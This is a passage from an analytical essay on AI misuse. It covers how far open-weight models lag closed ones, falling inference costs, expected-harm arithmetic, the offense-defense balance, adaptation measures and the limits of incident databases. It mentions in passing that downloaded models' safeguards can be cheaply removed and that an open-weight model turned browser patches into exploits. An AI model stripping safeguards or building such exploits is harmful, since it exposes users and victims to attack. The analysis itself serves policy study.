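The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

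Measuring the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models in months can make it look smaller than it is. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, but the best models have gained only 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The figures probably disagree because the best closed models improve in jumps, so the first closed model to reach an open-weight model's score has usually exceeded it by several points.

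For many of the harms in the table, the lag hardly matters because older models were already capable enough to cause them. GPT-4o, from 2024, could write the false clinical reports. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can complete tasks under eight hours, a range that includes the article about Shambaugh, which a person could have written in an afternoon. The lag matters more for abilities that are still improving, such as running a long campaign without supervision.

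The best open-weight models need far more powerful machines than most people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that estimate, now more than a year old, still holds, a home computer with such a card can run models as good as the best from sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. The real delay may be longer, because small models do unusually well on tests.

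Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that in cybersecurity, attackers get models without safeguards four to seven months after defenders get equally good closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The institute treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare. A software company can use those months to repair its programs, but it is much harder to see how a woman with a violent former partner could use them.

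### How fast prices fall

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter. Each quarter leaves 53% of the previous price, so after a year the remaining share is:

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.08

That is about a thirteenth of the original price. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of DNA sequencing also fell very quickly, but at a quarter of this pace.

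Some prices have fallen much faster. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from the same research. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. By mid-2026, the same score cost $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, compared with less than fifty-fold at the average pace, so this example is a poor basis for a forecast.

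Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year, which explains only a small part of the trend. Developers have also trained small models to imitate large ones and to reach an answer in fewer words. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which gave an earlier, rougher estimate of a five- to tenfold drop each year, warns that heavily compressed models tend to be more brittle and that tests may overstate their abilities. A model that answers science questions at almost no cost may still fail partway through a long search.

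If the average trend applied to the agent that identified Hacker News users for $1 to $4 each, the same attempt would cost between 8 and 31 cents a year later. Trying to identify a thousand critics would then cost between about $80 and $310. The saving would be negligible for almost any government, but it might make the attempt affordable for an angry teenager.

The price of the model matters much less when most of the money goes on something else. In the persuasion experiments, nearly all of it went on finding voters willing to talk. Grok's pictures were already free to users, but a cheaper model means the company can afford to give the tool to more people.

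Tabarrok thinks falling prices make open-weight models less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies can also offer the abilities of older models very cheaply. This is a good argument about competition for ordinary customers, but it is weaker for misuse, because people who choose an open-weight model to escape safeguards aren't choosing it for its price.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A million people have access to a chatbot, and one in 10,000 of them uses it to try to harm someone in a given year. One in ten of these attempts succeeds, harming one person.

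| Change | People who try | Successes | Victims per success | Victims a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A better model doubles the success rate | 100 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Instead, ten times as many people get access | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Both happen | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Each success also reaches five people | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Defences then halve the success rate | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 500 |

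Wider access adds more victims than the better model does, but only because the example multiplies access by ten and the model's effect by two. The defences prevent 500 cases a year, which is a large achievement, but there are still fifty times as many victims as at the start.

The factors also have different limits. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a harm that already succeeds one time in ten can become at most ten times as successful. ChatGPT had reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, so its audience could grow at most about tenfold from there. The number of victims per success has the most room to grow, especially if one person can leave a hundred agents running, but it will stay close to one for a stalker who targets only one woman.

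### Where multiplication fails

The example assumes new users are as likely to try as the old ones. But people who badly want to hurt somebody may have sought out the tool before it was easy to use. If only one in 40,000 of the nine million new users tries, they add 225 people to the original 100. With the better model's 20% success rate, there are then 65 victims instead of 200.

Grok's new users probably did the opposite, because the free button drew in people who had never looked for a nudify app. When a tool spreads because it has become easier to use, *a* can rise along with *N*, and the simple multiplication gives too low a figure.

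Political messages compete for attention, so their effects don't multiply in the same way. Suppose 100 political posts appear each day, ten of them from one propagandist, and a voter reads 50 at random. She sees about five of his. If AI lets him write 100 posts while everybody else still writes 90 in total, she sees about 26. But if the others also write ten times as much, his share returns to a tenth and she sees about five again. AI therefore helps him most while his rivals don't have it, which makes the first months after a new ability appears more dangerous than the years that follow. Even this early advantage would be smaller if voters had already chosen whom to follow.

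The same person can also be targeted repeatedly, so a thousand abusive pictures may show anywhere from one woman to a thousand. The last picture in a long series may hurt the victim less than the first, but a campaign that never stops can do more harm than the same pictures would separately.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

People on both sides of these conflicts will have better models. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment in some contests helps attackers at first and defenders later.

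An invasion is the simplest example. If each country has only a few soldiers, the defender can't guard a long border, and a slightly larger invading force can find a gap. Once both have enough soldiers, the defender can fill every gap, and more soldiers no longer help the invader get through.

Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

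usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers can use only those they find and defenders miss. If each side independently finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use about nine. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to nine at 90% and one at 99%. Better tools therefore make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

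The calculation assumes that a repair helps as soon as somebody writes it. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that an open-weight model could turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, which could leave users exposed to flaws that defenders had already found.

Experts disagree about how long attackers will keep the advantage in cybersecurity. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers have it now and may keep it for some time. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes that attackers may adopt AI tools earlier, but he expects defenders to gain more in the end because AI makes it cheap to repair code and lets a small organisation afford round-the-clock security. The Next Web's *Open-weight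 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a reply from Papadatos, a critic of open release, that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way criminals can.

Fake accounts may follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. A social network has a finite number of accounts, and the company that runs it can see all of them. With cheap enough AI, the company could check every account for signs of coordination, though a company such as X might choose not to.

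Anonymity fits this pattern only partly. The clues to identity in a person's posts are finite, like the flaws in a program, and AI can remove most of them from new text by rewriting it. But nobody can rewrite old comments in an archive that strangers have already downloaded. People who start writing now may reach the defenders' phase, while those with a long history of posts stay exposed.

No second phase is in sight for Uyghurs in China, because their attacker is the state, which also decides what phones they may use and whether they may hide anything. More investment by both sides would do little to help them, since the state can imprison them for investing in their own protection.

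Barak suggests that defenders will win many contests if they have more computing power than attackers and use it wisely. This could be true of a large platform or a bank. But a stalker's victim has no more computing power than the stalker, and her job limits the time she can spend defending herself. Her safety therefore depends on whether somebody with more resources acts for her.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

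If people can get a capable model without safeguards, somebody has to reduce the harm at a later point. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the route to harm into five steps: developers create an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, through trained refusals or limits on who gets a model. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the last three steps adaptation:

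- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example through a credible threat of punishment.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy reduces the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

In the expected-harm formula, avoidance mainly lowers *a*, defence lowers *s* and sometimes *v*, and remedy lowers *d*.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that control over models will weaken as more people can build them. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

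Suppose the defence in the worked example, which cut the number of victims from 1,000 to 500, was a safeguard inside one company's chatbot, and a fifth of the attackers switch to a model without it. They still harm 200 people and the rest harm 400, for a total of 600. If half of the attackers switch, the total is 750. A defence that protects the victim, such as a bank that checks identities properly, works whichever model the attacker uses.

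But many of the people in these cases didn't switch. Rescorla claims that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, but most of Grok's users were not sophisticated. X's charge and restrictions reduced the number of pictures. Under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, these measures are limits on spread, not adaptation. The Take It Down Act combines avoidance, which did not visibly deter people on deepfake forums, with a remedy, the 48-hour removal rule.

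Monitoring accounts can deter people in a way that refusals can't. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. If the worst outcome is a refusal, he may as well ask, but if the company might detect him and unravel his whole plan, asking is dangerous. The Iranian operation with seven invented journalists was exposed in roughly this way.

For election manipulation, Bernardi and colleagues list possible measures without judging how well they would work. Their examples of avoidance are criminal penalties and checks that a social media account belongs to a human. Penalties would do little to deter an operative in Moscow, and account checks would have done more against Matryoshka's bots than against Iran's stories in real newspapers. Their examples of defence include tools that detect AI content, but popular chatbots mostly failed when researchers asked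 them whether election pictures were real.

The most extreme remedy on the list is to hold the election again, which costs voters a completed vote, as it did in Romania.

Adaptation can also move the harm instead of reducing it. A woman who stops posting photographs is harder to target, and a survivor who stops asking for advice protects her anonymity, but both have given up something because of the threat. An estimate of *d* should include those losses. Adaptation also needs a government that wants to protect the victims. Uyghurs abroad may get help from the countries where they live, but those in Xinjiang can hardly expect protection from the police who threaten them.

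### Why incident counts are not rates

Judging whether any of this is working requires knowing how often each harm happens. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, gathers reports of harm from the news and from volunteers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both are useful for discovering new kinds of harm, but not for measuring how common a harm is.

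Calculating a rate of harm, such as victims per million users per year, requires both the number of victims and the number of users. The databases count only the cases reporters noticed, and they don't record how many people used the system or tried to misuse it. Reporters also lose interest as a type of harm becomes familiar. Suppose there are 100 cases of harassment by AI agents in one year and newspapers cover half of them. The next year there are 1,000 cases and newspapers cover 3%. The databases would show a drop from 50 cases to 30, even though the actual number had grown tenfold.

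The count of incidents can also rise while the number of cases stays the same, because after a scandal such as Grok's, editors look for similar stories and victims are more willing to come forward. Incidents also differ greatly in scale. A database may count the whole Grok affair, with its millions of images, as one incident and a single article about one programmer as another.

An annual survey of a random sample, with the same questions each year, would do much better. Respondents could first report whether anyone had harassed, impersonated or threatened them, and only then whether AI seemed to be involved, since many victims can't tell. Companies could publish how many users they have and how many accounts they closed for each kind of abuse, so researchers could calculate rates. OpenAI's count of police referrals is a start, but it needs a breakdown by type of harm.

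### Many small harms or time to adapt

Barak's essay considers how the arrival of AGI might end very badly. He thinks the most likely way is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine and no single event is decisive. In this scenario, disinformation and economic pain reduce trust, accidents frighten people, inequality grows, and governments swing between rushing AI into use and restricting it in a panic. He compares this with the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. He still expects things to go well more often than not.

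Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who studied the election deepfakes of 2024, make the best-known case for a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an ability, using it in products, and changing how people and organisations work, which is much slower. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have time to learn from early failures.

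Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a model can be the main place to stop misuse. A model that helps write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they would put most of the defences outside the model, for example in email filters. Bernardi and colleagues take a similar view, and Barak also wants stronger defences in society, so the disagreement is mostly about time.

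The argument that change will be slow is convincing for hospitals and factories, but harassers don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Grok's output rose fourteenfold in days. X restricted it about a week after the surge began, which supports the view that institutions can react, but the EU's ban on nudification systems didn't begin to apply until eleven months later. By most estimates, open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in less time than that.

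On the other hand, several of the cases went much as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict. Deepfake celebrities failed to find an audience, chatbots that persuaded paid volunteers had little effect on ordinary users, and banks still ask for identification. These obstacles existed before the models and don't disappear when models score higher on tests.

The cases give Barak's scenario only limited support. Job losses, inequality and rivalry between great powers are central to it, and none of these is a deliberate harm like those in the table. But in both the cases and the scenario, dealing with the harms depends on the same few institutions. The police, the courts and the platforms' safety teams all handle stalkers, deepfakes and election fraud, and their capacity is limited.

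Small harms could together do more damage than their sum if they overwhelm the people who respond to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's staff can handle 1,000 reports of abuse a day. At 900 reports a day, every victim gets an answer. If reports rise by less than a quarter, to 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a year 36,500 people are waiting, and the service is nearly useless.

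The same AI could help the staff read reports faster, so the backlog isn't inevitable. Barak points out that governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks and to climate change over decades. He fears that AI, like climate change, may be "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". Grok's pictures provoked a response within days because everyone could see them. Stalking by chatbot and the unmasking of anonymous writers happen out of sight, so institutions may be slowest to adapt to them.
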